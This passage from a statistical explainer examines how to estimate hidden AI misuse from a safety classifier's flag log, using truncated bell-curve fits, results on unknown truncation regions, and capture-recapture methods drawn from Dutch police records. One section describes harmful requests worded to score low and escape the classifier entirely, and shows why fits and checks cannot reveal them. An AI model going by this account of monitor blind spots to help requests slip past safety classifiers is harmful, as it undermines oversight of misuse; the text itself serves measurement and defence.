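This is a squared distance from the visible cases to the whole population, in units of the visible cases' spread. It grows as the fit extrapolates further.

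In the invented log, α = 1 and λ = 1.525. The averages of *z* and *z*² are 1.525 and 2.525 among visible cases, and 0 and 1 among all cases, so both entries of *d* are 1.525. The formulas for a truncated bell curve also give

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.199 & 0.724 \\ 0.724 & 2.724 \end{pmatrix}$$

and therefore

$$d^{\mathsf T} C^{-1} d = \frac{1.525^2 \times (2.724 - 2\times 0.724 + 0.199)}{0.199 \times 2.724 - 0.724^2} \approx 192$$

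The answer is so big because the denominator is only 0.018 (0.542 minus 0.524). Among high scores, *z* and *z*² rise almost in step (their correlation is 0.98), so it is hard to tell from the data whether the curve has a higher mean or a wider spread, and the two possibilities imply very different totals.

With 159 cases, the variance of the log is 192 / 159, or about 1.2, and its square root is 1.1. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times that in each direction, and e<sup>2.15</sup> is about 8.6, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of nearly nine each way. The same calculation at other levels of visibility gives:

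| Share of harmful requests visible | Variance of the log of the total | Factor each way with 159 visible cases | Visible cases needed for a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14/*n* | 1.8 | 110 |
| 16% | 192/*n* | 8.6 | 1,500 |
| 2.3% | 1,780/*n* | 700 | 14,000 |

(Chance also affects how many harmful requests land above the threshold in the first place. At 16% visibility this adds 0.84/*n*, which is negligible.)

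Galton's method suited his horses because half the curve was visible, which makes a hundred or so cases enough for a usable answer. If a safety classifier misses most harmful requests, the method needs thousands of confirmed ones, and the number rises as the classifier becomes less sensitive.

Even the factor of nine understates the method's uncertainty. Dividing 1,000 by 8.6 gives a lower limit of 116, which can't be right, because reviewers have already confirmed 159. The approximation fails because it assumes that the likelihood falls off equally fast in both directions. A better interval keeps every curve whose likelihood isn't significantly worse than the best one's. If the 159 scores have exactly the mean and spread that the true curve predicts, this interval runs from about 320 harmful requests to more than the million requests in the entire log, so its upper limit is useless.

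Knowing the spread would help most. If the analyst knew that σ was 2 and had to estimate only the mean, the variance would drop from 192/*n* to about 12/*n*, and the factor each way from 8.6 to 1.7. The analyst could try to estimate σ by scoring a test set of known harmful requests, but that works only if the test set resembles real misuse. If it does, the analyst could measure the classifier's sensitivity on it directly, without fitting a curve.

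All these figures treat the 159 requests as independent. If a few dozen accounts sent them, and many are near-copies, they contain less information than 159 unrelated requests, and the true interval is even wider.

### What else has to be true

The calculations so far gave the method everything it asks for. In a real log, it needs:

- the scores of the flagged requests, not only the flags;
- a review that has removed the false positives;
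- one fixed threshold, which the analyst knows;
- the correct shape of curve, below the threshold as well as above it;
- missed cases that come from the same population as the caught ones.

A log of flags without scores fails at once, since 159 is just a number and every curve can be scaled to produce it.

The review matters because fitting one curve to harmful and harmless flags together can fail or mislead. Suppose the harmless requests in the invented log also follow a bell curve with standard deviation 2, centred on about −3.8, which would produce the 341 false positives. Most of these score only slightly above 3, while the harmful requests reach higher scores. If all 500 flags are fitted together, the ratio from the table above is about 1.01, so no bell curve fits. A slightly different mixture would have given a ratio below 1 and a meaningless estimate, with no sign that anything was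 wrong.

Thresholds move when a company retunes its classifier. If the analyst knows when that happened, there is a simple repair, which is to discard everything below the highest threshold used in the period. Galton did something similar when he dropped the horses closest to the limit. It costs data, though: moving the cut-off in the invented log from 3 to 3.5 leaves about 106 of the 159 cases. The repair doesn't work for a two-stage system like the one Anthropic built for weapons requests, where a cheap probe decides which exchanges get a combined score at all. Whether a request appears in that log depends on two scores, and a single cut-off on one of them doesn't describe it. (If the analyst doesn't know which region of scores the log covers, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that no amount of data is enough.)

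The bell curve is a convenient guess at the distribution's shape. A logistic curve is also symmetrical with a single peak, but has somewhat heavier tails. Fitted to the same mean and standard deviation of the visible cases, it puts about 49% of harmful requests above the threshold, for a total of roughly 330 instead of 1,000. The two curves look much alike in a sketch, and 159 cases are too few to tell them apart statistically.

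An analyst can check the fit by comparing the curve with a histogram of the visible scores, or by raising the cut-off and fitting again. If the bell curve is right, the estimated total should stay about the same as the cut-off rises, apart from chance, and a steady drift means something is wrong. With a few thousand cases, these are decent tests of the curve above the threshold, but they can't confirm that the same shape continues below 3, where most of the estimated total lies.

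### Converting scores to log-odds

Many classifiers produce scores between 0 and 1, which can't follow a bell curve exactly because a bell curve has no limits. The usual remedy is to convert each score *q* to log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.953 becomes 3, and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The conversion spreads out the scores crowded just below 1, and the result may look much more like the end of a bell curve. It keeps the requests in the same order, so the same ones stay visible above the threshold.

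Fitting a bell curve can't restore detail that the log has lost. If the invented scores are log-odds and the log rounds the original scores to two decimals, about 16 of the 159 harmful requests would appear as 1.00, for which the log-odds are infinite. Those are the highest scores, which strongly affect the fit's estimate of how quickly the curve falls.

Converting the scores also can't guarantee the shape of the distribution below the threshold. Some conversion turns any smooth distribution into a bell curve, but finding it requires knowing the whole distribution. A conversion that works well above the threshold could be stretched or squeezed below it without moving any visible score. An analyst who tries several conversions and keeps the one with the best-looking histogram has therefore chosen among them using only the visible scores. It would be more honest to report the estimated total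 under each conversion that fits acceptably, even though those totals may vary widely.

### A thousand requests that leave no trace

The invented log could include another 1,000 harmful requests, from people who have learned to word them so that they get low scores from the classifier. If those scores follow a bell curve with mean −3 and standard deviation 1, the threshold of 3 is six standard deviations above the mean. About one in a billion such requests would score that high, so the expected number of additional flags is about 0.000001.

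| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 159 | 159 |
| True sensitivity | 15.9% | 8.0% |
| Estimate if the fit recovers the visible group's curve | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The amount of misuse has doubled, but the visible scores are exactly the same, so every check in the previous sections gives the same result as before. The histogram still matches the bell curve, and the estimate stays the same when the cut-off rises, because that curve is the right one for the group the classifier can detect.

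More data would make the result more misleading, because the interval would narrow around the wrong number. With 159 visible cases, the interval is wide enough to include the true total of 2,000. With a hundred times as much data (100,000 ordinary harmful requests, 100,000 evasive ones and 15,900 visible cases), the uncertainty would shrink to a factor of 1.24 each way, and the analyst would report between about 81,000 and 124,000 harmful requests when the true total was 200,000. The interval accounts only for chance error and assumes that a single bell curve describes everyone.

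Fitting a second bell curve for the evasive requests wouldn't show how many there are. They contribute nothing to the visible data, so 1,000 of them fit exactly as well as none or 50,000. Lowering the threshold would eventually reveal them, but the harmless requests in the earlier example are centred on −3.8, close to the evasive ones. A threshold of −3 would catch half of the evasive requests and also flag about 345,000 harmless ones.

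The method can fail even when the two groups are closer together than this. It works only if the harmful requests below the threshold follow the same bell curve as those above it. That was a reasonable assumption for horses, since a trotter that takes 2:31 is much like one that takes 2:29. Unlike the horses, people who misuse AI systems often have good reason to avoid being flagged, and those who succeed are missing from the sample.

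No one appears to have published an estimate of misuse based on fitting a truncated normal to an AI company's log. Outsiders would struggle to try it, because the companies' public reports give counts of flags, bans and cases but not the scores of individual requests. A company could try it on its own data, but if its classifier scores every request, it has little reason to guess at the scores below the threshold when it could keep a sample of those requests and have someone read them.

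## What is proved when the flagged region is unknown, and what a total count adds

The fit to the invented log assumed that the analyst knew the threshold. An outsider with a file of flagged scores may not know it, and the company itself may not have recorded every change to it. A log might also include the total number of requests, which the fit did not use. Not knowing the threshold matters less than one might expect, at least with a single score. Knowing the total also helps less than one might expect.

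### A threshold nobody wrote down

With one score and one fixed threshold, the lowest flagged score is a close estimate of the threshold. In the invented log, the lowest of the 159 harmful scores will exceed the threshold of 3 by about 0.008 on average.

Borchert, Michael and Saunders (2026), in *Estimation of Parameters of the Truncated Normal Distribution with Unknown Bounds*, correct for most of that gap. They estimate it from how densely the curve packs cases near the cut-off, and subtract it from the lowest score. They then alternate between two steps. From the current curve they calculate how many cases the cut-off must have hidden, which would be 841 here if the curve were right. Then they refit the curve as though the visible scores were the top 159 of 1,000, and repeat until the numbers settle. (The 841 comes from the assumed curve, so it is exactly as uncertain as the curve.)

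The error in the estimated threshold shrinks in proportion to the number of cases, while the errors in the estimated mean and spread shrink only in proportion to its square root. Not knowing the threshold therefore makes the estimates only slightly less accurate, provided the threshold did not change.

An unrecorded change in the threshold is much worse. Suppose the company raised it from 3 to 3.5 halfway through the period. The log would contain about 132 harmful requests, with the lowest score still just above 3. An analyst who fitted a bell curve cut off at 3 would conclude that 57% of harmful requests were visible and estimate a total of about 230 instead of 1,000. This happens because the change thins out the scores between 3 and 3.5, so the curve seems to level off towards a nearby peak. If the flags are dated and there are enough of them each week, plotting the lowest score for each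 week should reveal the jump.

### When the region can have any shape

Many systems use more than one score to flag requests. Anthropic's weapons classifier uses a probe's score and a combined score, and OpenAI's moderation model gives 13 scores. An analyst might also describe requests by features such as length or the age of the account. The flagged requests then lie in a region of a space with several dimensions, and the bell curve becomes a bell-shaped cloud. Here *d* is the number of features, and the visible share *s* is the fraction of the cloud inside the region. For harmful requests, *s* is the classifier's sensitivity.

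Daskalakis and colleagues proved that an analyst who knows the region can recover the cloud, whatever the region's shape. The analyst knows the region if they can check whether any given point lies inside it. The procedure uses the mean and covariance of the visible cases as its first guess. It then draws imaginary cases from the current guess until one lands in the region, compares that one with a real case, and adjusts the guess slightly to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, the guess is close to the true cloud.

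The guarantee bounds the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two curves assign to the same event. To get within ε, the procedure needs about *d*²/ε² visible cases, times a factor that depends on *s*. The visible share must be at least some constant, such as 1% in the paper's example.

A classifier with 15.9% sensitivity passes that test easily, but the guarantee is weaker for counting. An error of ε in the curve allows an error of ε in the visible share, and the estimated total is the number of visible cases divided by that share. If ε is 0.05 and the true share is 15.9%, the fitted share could be anywhere from 10.9% to 20.9%, so 159 visible cases would imply between about 760 and 1,460 harmful requests. If the true share is 1%, the fitted share could be anywhere from 0 to 6%, and the estimated total would have no upper limit. Getting the same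 relative precision at 1% as at 15.9% requires an ε about 16 times smaller, and therefore about 250 times as many cases.

The factor that depends on *s* gets worse too. Daskalakis and colleagues rely on the likelihood having a well-defined peak, and their bound on its curvature falls with the fourth power of the visible share. Reducing that share from 16% to 1% weakens the bound more than 60,000-fold.

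In practice, a company can run its classifier on any text, but the procedure needs verdicts on made-up combinations of features, such as "400 words long, from a three-day-old account". The classifier can give such verdicts only if those features are the numbers on which it bases its decision.

If the region is unknown and could be anything, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the original curve, even with a single score and infinitely many cases. Suppose two bell curves overlap by 15.9%. From the cases that either curve generates, randomly delete just enough at each score to bring the density down to the lower of the two curves. The remaining cases follow the overlap whichever curve they came from, so it is impossible to tell from them which curve it was. A region made of countless tiny slivers, chosen at random, has the same effect as this random deletion.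 With 15.9% of cases visible, no method can guarantee a curve within 0.42 of the truth, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

In that construction both curves leave the same share visible, so the analyst loses the shape of the curve but not the total. A simpler construction is enough to lose the total. Suppose the flagged region skips every other sliver, hiding half the requests at every score. The visible scores then trace the same curve with half as many cases, and the analyst cannot tell from them that the other half exists.

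Real classifiers are not that extreme, but they can flag one wording of a request and miss a close paraphrase, which looks rather like slivers in a space of coarse features. *Gaussian Mean Testing under Truncation* (2025), which studies tests of whether a mean has a given value, proves a related limit for cases where little is missing. If the region is arbitrary and unknown, no sample size gives an accuracy much finer than the hidden share.

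### Simple regions with unknown boundaries

In a more realistic case, between a known region and an arbitrary one, the analyst knows roughly what kind of rule the classifier applies but not its details. *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation* (Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2019) assumes that the region belongs to a family of limited complexity. One measure of complexity it uses is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that regions in the family can separate in every possible way. It is 1 if each region is everything above some threshold, and 3 if each region is everything on one side of some line in a plane.

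They prove that about *d*²/ε² + VC/ε visible cases, times a power of 1/*s*, are enough. A single flat boundary in the space of 13 moderation scores has a VC dimension of 14. With ε = 0.05, the first term is 67,600 and the second is 280, so not knowing where the boundary lies adds very little. But the first term applies even if the boundary is known, and 67,600 (before constants) is far more than the 159 cases in the invented log.

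The method used in the proof is also impractical. For each candidate curve, the analyst picks the least probable region in the family that still contains every visible case, then compares the candidates against the data, and there are far too many candidates to do this in practice. Kontonis and colleagues also give a faster method for features that vary independently of one another, but the number of cases it needs is *d* raised to a power that grows as ε or *s* shrinks. When the regions are complicated enough, every method needs a very large number of cases. Kontonis and colleagues construct a family for which even locating the mean to within one standard deviation takes on the order of 2<sup>*d*/2</sup> cases, or about a million with 40 features.

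These theorems apply only if the analyst can defend a lower bound on the visible share. For misuse, that is a lower bound on sensitivity, which limits the total number of harmful requests even without a curve. If reviewers have confirmed 159 harmful requests and sensitivity is at least 1%, there were at most about 15,900 in total.

Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2024), in *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians*, extended the work to bell-shaped clouds with correlated features and to some other families of curves, including products of exponential curves. They again assume a visible share of at least a constant such as 1%. For two kinds of region, the number of cases and the running time grow only as a power of *d*/ε:

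- a *halfspace*, everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is what a threshold on a weighted sum of scores produces;
- a box with sides parallel to the axes, which is what a rule produces if it flags a request only when every score is within its own limits.

If a system flags a request when any one of 13 scores is too high, the flagged region is the outside of a box, which the fast method doesn't cover. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Learning Truncated Gaussians* (2024) shows why a fast method needs some limit on the region's shape. It proves that for some fairly simple families, such as the outside of a union of boxes, the computation needed grows exponentially as ε shrinks, even when more than half the cases are visible. The result applies to any algorithm that uses the data only through averages, as most standard ones do.

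Using a family of curves other than the bell curve helps only if the analyst knows which family to use. A logistic curve fitted to the invented log gave an estimate of 330 harmful requests, while the bell curve gave 1,000. The analyst can't use these theorems to choose between the two.

*Fast algorithms for learning a Gaussian under halfspace truncation* (Liu, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest method for halfspaces. It uses the skewness of the visible cases, a measure of how lopsided their distribution is. Skewness depends only on how many standard deviations separate the cut-off from the mean, and it changes steadily with that distance. The analyst can therefore calculate the distance from the skewness, and then the original mean and covariance from short formulas.

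In the invented log, the sample of 159 is too small for skewness to reliably distinguish the true curve from the alternative with 2,900 harmful requests. The visible skewness is 1.32 for the true curve and 1.46 for the alternative, and its standard error is about 0.3, about twice the difference.

Liu and colleagues also compare how the guarantees weaken as the visible share *s* falls. For the earlier efficient methods with unknown regions, the number of cases needed grows exponentially in 1/*s*. Taken literally, going from 16% visible to 1% multiplies it by a 41-digit number. Their own bound grows with the 14th power of log(1/*s*), so the same drop multiplies it by about 380,000. These are upper limits from proofs, and the methods may need far fewer cases in practice, but the limits offer no reassurance when a classifier catches only 1% of misuse.

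Liu and colleagues' version for contaminated data tolerates only a small fraction of contaminating cases, and that fraction shrinks as the number of features grows. In the invented log, 68% of the flags are harmless, so reviewers would have to remove those first. Liu and colleagues can also handle two flat boundaries at once, but only if the boundaries are at right angles and the covariance is already known. The boundaries in Anthropic's two-stage system aren't at right angles, because one is on the probe's score and the other is on a combination that includes the same score.

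### Learning what harmful requests look like from examples

In general, one can't skip the curve and learn the boundary between harmful and harmless requests directly from confirmed harmful ones. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) recounts results from the late 1980s showing that examples from one side aren't enough to learn even a straight boundary in a plane if the data can have any distribution.

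They get around this with a reference sample, which doesn't have to match the real data exactly. Roughly, any kind of case that is common in the real data must not be vanishingly rare in the reference sample. Their method looks for the region that contains nearly all the positive examples and the fewest reference cases. It repeats this search on whatever part of the space remains doubtful and keeps the intersection of the results. Under this assumption about the reference sample, every family with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable.

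A company could use ordinary traffic as its reference sample, but the theorem also needs a random sample of all harmful requests, and the 159 in the safety log are only those that scored above the threshold. So the method would draw a tight boundary around the kind of misuse the classifier already catches.

This approach also needs a very accurate rule. When one request in a thousand is harmful, a rule that calls everything harmless is wrong only 0.1% of the time, so a useful rule needs an error rate well below that. For an error rate of 0.05%, the general bound is on the order of four million positive examples per unit of VC dimension, even if the reference sample matches the real data perfectly. The fast version also assumes a known minimum for the share of positives, which here is the prevalence of harmful requests.

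### What the total would add to the fit

These results all concern truncated samples, in which the number of hidden cases is unknown. Now suppose the log also records the total number of requests, so the analyst knows that 999,500 scored below the threshold.

For *n* visible scores, the truncated likelihood from the previous section is

$$L_{\text{truncated}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{1-\Phi(\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}$$

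If the analyst also knows that *m* cases from the same curve fell below the threshold, the censored likelihood is

$$L_{\text{censored}} = \Phi(\alpha)^m \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Each hidden case contributes Φ(α), the probability of falling below the threshold, to the likelihood. The division by 1 − Φ(α) is no longer needed because the sample now counts every case. The total constrains the curve much more tightly, since about *n*/(*n* + *m*) of the area under it must lie above the threshold.

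The best-known use of this likelihood is the Tobit model, which the economist James Tobin published in 1958. Suppose a survey records everyone's age, education and hours of paid work. People without jobs all report zero hours, though some would take a job for slightly better pay and others wouldn't at any wage. The model gives each person an underlying inclination to work, which is a weighted sum of their characteristics plus bell-shaped noise. Hours equal this inclination when it is positive and zero otherwise. A worker contributes the height of the bell curve at their hours to the likelihood, and a person without a job contributes the probability, given their characteristics, of being below zero. In a truncated regression, the people below the limit would be missing from the data, along with their ages and education. *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression* (Daskalakis,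 Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) treats that as the harder problem. It cites Hausman and Wise's study of workers' earnings, which used a survey of only families with incomes below one and a half times the 1967 poverty line.

For the safety log, a censored fit to the harmful scores needs *m* to be the number of harmful requests below the threshold, which is 841. The log gives only the total below the threshold, 999,500, which also includes 998,659 harmless requests. An analyst who knew the 841 could add it to the 159 harmful requests that were flagged and wouldn't need the fit.

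A Tobit model doesn't avoid this. If the company had kept the length, country and account age of every unflagged request, the model could estimate the missing scores, but it still wouldn't show which of those requests were harmful.

The total count does help estimate the curve for harmless requests, though the curve of interest is the one for misuse. Because 99.9% of the unflagged requests are harmless, a censored fit to the 341 false positives works about as well with the count of all unflagged requests (999,500) as with the exact count of harmless ones (998,659).

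### Fitting two curves to all the traffic

A more sensible use of the total is to model both groups together. Let *p* be prevalence, let *h* and *k* be the curves for harmful and harmless scores, and let *H*(*T*) and *K*(*T*) be the shares of each below the threshold. If reviewers have sorted the flags, the likelihood is

$$L = \bigl[p\,H(T)+(1-p)\,K(T)\bigr]^{999{,}500}\;\prod_{\text{harmful flags}} p\,h(x_i)\;\prod_{\text{harmless flags}} (1-p)\,k(x_j)$$

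With two bell curves, the five unknowns are *p*, two means and two spreads. The hope is that an exponent as large as 999,500 will force the estimate of *p* to the right value.

A total count doesn't settle the prevalence, because it adds only one number about the unflagged requests. We can compare the true curve with the alternative that implies 2,900 harmful requests, a prevalence of 0.29%.

| | Prevalence 0.1% | Prevalence 0.29% |
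|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 159 | 159 |
| Harmless, flagged | 341 | 341 |
| Harmful, not flagged | 841 | 2,741 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 998,659 | 996,759 |
| All unflagged requests | 999,500 | 999,500 |
| False-positive rate | 0.0341% | 0.0342% |

The second column needs only a tiny increase in the false-positive rate to match the log, which the fit can produce by moving the centre of the harmless curve by about 0.001.

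If the analyst somehow knew the false-positive rate exactly, no such adjustment would be possible. The higher prevalence would then mean 1,900 fewer harmless requests and 0.65 fewer false positives, but the number of false positives varies by chance by about 18 in either direction. The difference would reach two standard errors only after more than three billion requests. By then the log would contain about half a million confirmed harmful scores, and the shape of their distribution would have settled the question long before.

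If the company kept all million scores instead of only the number below the threshold, the fit could use the whole histogram. Between scores of 0 and 3, the model predicts about 29,110 requests at the lower prevalence and about 29,400 at the higher one, a difference of roughly 290. Chance variation in that count is about 170, so a few months of similar traffic could distinguish the two prevalences if both curves were exactly right.

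But nearly all requests in that range are harmless. If the harmless curve had 1% more requests there than a perfect bell curve, the extra 290 or so would look just as if misuse had nearly tripled. It would be unreasonable to expect ordinary traffic, with its homework, code and recipes, to follow a bell curve that closely.

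## Dutch police records: estimating people never caught from those caught repeatedly

A log without scores can still be useful if it records which account each flag belongs to. Some accounts will have one flag, fewer will have two, and even fewer will have three. The rarer second flags are, the larger the share of offending accounts the classifier has probably never flagged. Dutch researchers have used the same reasoning since the 1990s to estimate how many undocumented immigrants the police never caught.

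### From second flags to accounts with none

Suppose a log contains 900 harmful accounts with one flag and 90 with two. If flags arrive independently, and every harmful account gets them at the same average rate of λ per period, the number of flags per account follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^j}{j!}$$

Write *f*<sub>0</sub>, *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> for the number of accounts with no flags, one flag and two. The formula makes *f*<sub>2</sub>/*f*<sub>1</sub> equal to λ/2, so λ is 2 × 90/900, or 0.2. It also makes *f*<sub>1</sub>/*f*<sub>0</sub> equal to λ, so *f*<sub>0</sub> is 900/0.2, or 4,500. In general,

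$$f_0 = \frac{f_1}{\lambda} = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The *zero-truncated Poisson* estimate also uses the accounts with three or more flags. As with the truncated bell curve, the analyst scales up the visible part, here by dividing each probability by 1 − e<sup>−λ</sup>. The average number of flags per listed account is then λ/(1 − e<sup>−λ</sup>). The analyst finds the λ that matches the average in the log, and estimates the total from the *n* accounts listed:

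$$\hat N = \frac{n}{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

A Poisson distribution with λ = 0.2 predicts six accounts with three flags, which makes 996 in the log and about 5,500 in all.

Chance could put the estimate of 4,500 off by a factor of about 1.3 in either direction. An estimate from a bell curve fitted to the same number of scores, at a similar level of visibility, would be uncertain by a factor of more than two. The Poisson method is more precise because it has only one unknown and extrapolates only one step, from one flag to none.

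### Why the formula gives a lower bound

Harmful accounts won't all have the same λ, since some send hundreds of requests and others send two. *Estimating the Population Size for Capture—Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability* (Chao, 1987) deals with this problem for animals that differ in how easy they are to trap. When λ varies, *f*<sub>1</sub>²/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>) is a lower bound, usually called Chao's bound, on the number never seen.

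The proof takes a few lines. Let λ vary between accounts and write E for the average over all *N* of them. The expected counts are

$$f_0 = N\,E[e^{-\lambda}], \qquad f_1 = N\,E[\lambda e^{-\lambda}], \qquad 2f_2 = N\,E[\lambda^2 e^{-\lambda}]$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the square of an average product, (E[*uv*])², is never more than E[*u*²] × E[*v*²]. Taking *u* = e<sup>−λ/2</sup> and *v* = λe<sup>−λ/2</sup> gives

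$$f_1^2 \le f_0 \times 2f_2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f_0 \ge \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The two sides are equal only if every account has the same λ.

The gap can be large. In this example, the 900 and 90 come from two groups of accounts:

| | Rarely flagged (λ = 0.05) | Often flagged (λ = 0.5) | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| Two flags | 15 | 75 | 90 |
| No flags | 12,000 | 600 | 12,600 |
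| Formula's answer | 12,000 | 600 | 4,500 |

Most accounts with two flags come from the often-flagged group, so they make the whole population look easier to catch than it is. The formula gives the right answer within each group, so an analyst who can tell the groups apart should apply it to each one and add the results.

### The 1,880 people the police failed to expel

Van der Heijden, Bustami and colleagues, in *Point and interval estimation of the population size* (2003), used police records from 1995 for Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht. The records listed 4,392 undocumented immigrants and how often the police had caught each one. The researchers analysed only the 1,880 whom the authorities hadn't effectively expelled, often because their home country wouldn't take them back. (In some cases the police had simply left the person at the Belgian border, which the files recorded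 as "set out in a southern direction".)

Of these people, the police caught 1,645 once, 183 twice and 52 more often. Chao's lower bound on the number never caught is 1,645²/(2 × 183), or about 7,400. The zero-truncated Poisson estimate is only 5,200, which suggests that people differed in how easily they were caught. The few with four or more arrests raise the estimate of λ for everyone, which lowers the estimated number never caught.

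Van der Heijden and colleagues therefore let λ depend on covariates (recorded characteristics such as age). Each person caught then stands for 1/(1 − e<sup>−λ</sup>) people with the same characteristics, so someone with a one-in-ten chance of being caught counts as ten.

| Covariates | Estimated total, including those caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,080 | 6,363–7,797 |
| Sex | 7,319 | 6,504–8,134 |
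| Sex and age | 7,807 | 6,637–8,976 |
| Sex, age and nationality | 12,690 | 7,186–18,194 |

Adding the reason for the arrest changed almost nothing, so the researchers' best estimate was 12,690. The increase came from including nationality. The police caught 64 Surinamese immigrants, one of them twice, and 93 Turkish immigrants, three of them twice. From only four repeat arrests, the model estimates about 4,100 people in these two groups, a third of the total. In the 2018–2023 data, the numbers for both nationalities were so small that their estimates tended to infinity, and the researchers had to merge them into larger groups.

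The model also fit the data imperfectly. It predicted that 234 people would be caught twice and three would be caught four times, but the actual counts were 183 and 13. Van der Heijden and colleagues concluded that people still differed in ways the covariates missed, and that 12,690 was an underestimate.

Böhning and van der Heijden (2009), in *A covariate adjustment for zero-truncated approaches*, reanalysed the data with a method that estimates λ only from people caught once or twice, so that a few people with many arrests can't distort it. With the same three covariates, the total rose to 16,129 (interval 9,973 to 22,286). The choice of method made a bigger difference in their Bangkok example, where treatment centres recorded 3,114 methamphetamine users with one contact and 163 with two. Using only those two groups raised the estimate from about 15,300 users, under the ordinary Poisson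 method, to about 33,700.

Another option is the negative binomial distribution, which has a second unknown for how much people differ. Cruyff and Van der Heijden (2014), in *Sensitivity analysis and calibration of population size estimates*, warn that zero-truncated data can't determine that second unknown. They suggest fixing it at several values and checking how much the estimated total changes. Estimating the bell curve's mean and spread involved much the same problem.

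### What expulsions and bans do to the estimate

Chao's proof assumes that being caught once doesn't change a person's chance of being caught again. The Dutch records show what happens when this assumption fails, because the researchers also published the counts for the people they left out.

| | Caught once | Caught twice | Caught more often | Formula's answer for those never caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
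| Not effectively expelled | 1,645 | 183 | 52 | 7,400 |
| Effectively expelled | 1,999 | 33 | 4 | 60,500 |

The two groups in the police files are about the same size, but the formula estimates eight times as many people never caught for the second group. The groups may differ in other ways, but the main reason is surely that people in the second group were sent home, so the Dutch police had little chance to arrest them again.

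A ban does the same to an account. In the invented example, suppose the company starts banning accounts after a first flag, and this halves the number with two flags from 90 to 45. The formula then gives 900²/(2 × 45), or 9,000 accounts never flagged instead of 4,500, though misuse hasn't changed. The 45 accounts that would have had a second flag now have only one, and counting them among the accounts flagged once raises the estimate to about 9,900. If the company banned every account at its first flag, *f*<sub>2</sub> would be zero and the estimate would be infinite.

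Stricter enforcement removes repeat flags from the log, which makes hidden misuse look more common. An analyst comparing two periods could easily mistake this effect for evidence that a crackdown had led offenders to hide their misuse.

The Dutch team's latest report, *Schattingen onrechtmatig in Nederland verblijvende vreemdelingen medio 2018-2019 tot medio 2022-2023* (van der Heijden, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026), corrects for expulsions by estimating λ from people the authorities didn't expel and assuming that expelled people with the same characteristics had been equally easy to catch. A company could do the same with accounts it left open. If it had chosen at random which accounts to ban, the open ones would give λ = 0.2 and the correct total. But companies presumably ban the worst offenders first. Those accounts probably send more harmful requests and so have a higher λ than the open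 ones, in which case this method would give too high a total.

A second correction uses dates to count only the days on which a person was free to be caught. In *Simulatie Recurrent Events Model*, Cruyff, van Gils and van der Heijden (2013) found that allowing for time in detention substantially lowered the 2009 estimate of undocumented immigrants, although the detention records were hard to assemble and of uncertain quality. An AI company knows exactly when it closed each account, so its data should be better, but the method still works only if some accounts stay open after their first flag.

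Chao's bound also has a variant that ignores the singles. Böhning, Kaskasamkul and van der Heijden, in *A modification of Chao’s lower bound estimator in the case of one-inflation*, estimate the number seen once from those seen twice and three times, then take the usual step down to zero. For Poisson counts, this gives

$$f_0 \ge \frac{2}{9}\,\frac{f_2^3}{f_3^2}$$

A test of the new formula used 500 simulated Poisson counts with 500 extra counts of one added. The true number of zeros was 186. Chao's formula estimated 2,434 zeros, and the new formula estimated 186.

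The variant helps if something happens only at the first flag, such as banning half the accounts and never banning the rest. It doesn't help if every flag carries the same risk of a ban, because bans then reduce the number of accounts flagged three times by an even larger proportion than the number flagged twice. In the invented example, a 50% chance of a ban at each flag would raise the variant's estimate from 4,500 to about 9,900, the same error as before. The variant is also much less precise, because only six accounts were flagged three times. Chance alone makes its estimate uncertain by a factor of more than five in either direction.

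### Checks against other figures

The Dutch estimates can't be checked against a true count, because nobody knows how many undocumented immigrants there were. The 2026 report does compare them with results from a second method, which uses the overlap between the police records and those of the International Organization for Migration, an agency that helps migrants return home. If a fifth of the people on one list also appear on the other, the other list presumably covers about a fifth of all undocumented immigrants.

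| | Repeat arrests | Overlap of two lists |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | 20,197 | 20,639 |
| 2022–2023 | 20,065 | 58,252 |

The methods agree almost perfectly in 2021–2022 but differ threefold the next year, because the number of people on both lists fell from 230 to 114. The researchers couldn't explain the swings and reasonably moved the overlap estimates to an appendix. Since the swings are unexplained, the close match in 2021–2022 is no evidence for the repeat-arrest method.

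Dutch police data on domestic violence in 2009 provide a different check. Böhning and colleagues found signs that the data contained too many people identified only once. The police identified 15,169 perpetrators once, 1,957 twice and 393 three times. Chao's formula gave 117,577 perpetrators never identified, and the variant gave 48,527. The second figure implies that the police knew of 27% of perpetrators, which fits other research estimating that people report 15% to 30% of domestic crimes. However, this agreement depends on the choice of distribution. Both figures assume a geometric distribution, which is more spread out than a Poisson. The Poisson version of the variant gives about 10,800, which would mean the police knew of 62%.

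Van der Heijden and colleagues' estimates fell from about 194,000 in 1997 to 20,000 in 2022–2023, partly because EU enlargement gave many eastern Europeans the right to stay. They trust the trend more than the level, arguing that the method's errors were probably similar throughout. That argument would be weak for Anthropic, because its bans rose so much in 2026 that the distortion from them is unlikely to have stayed constant.

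### Applying it to accounts

A safety log can break the assumptions in other ways besides bans. Each row below starts from the same 900 and 90 and changes one thing.

| Change | One flag | Two flags | Formula's answer | True number never flagged |
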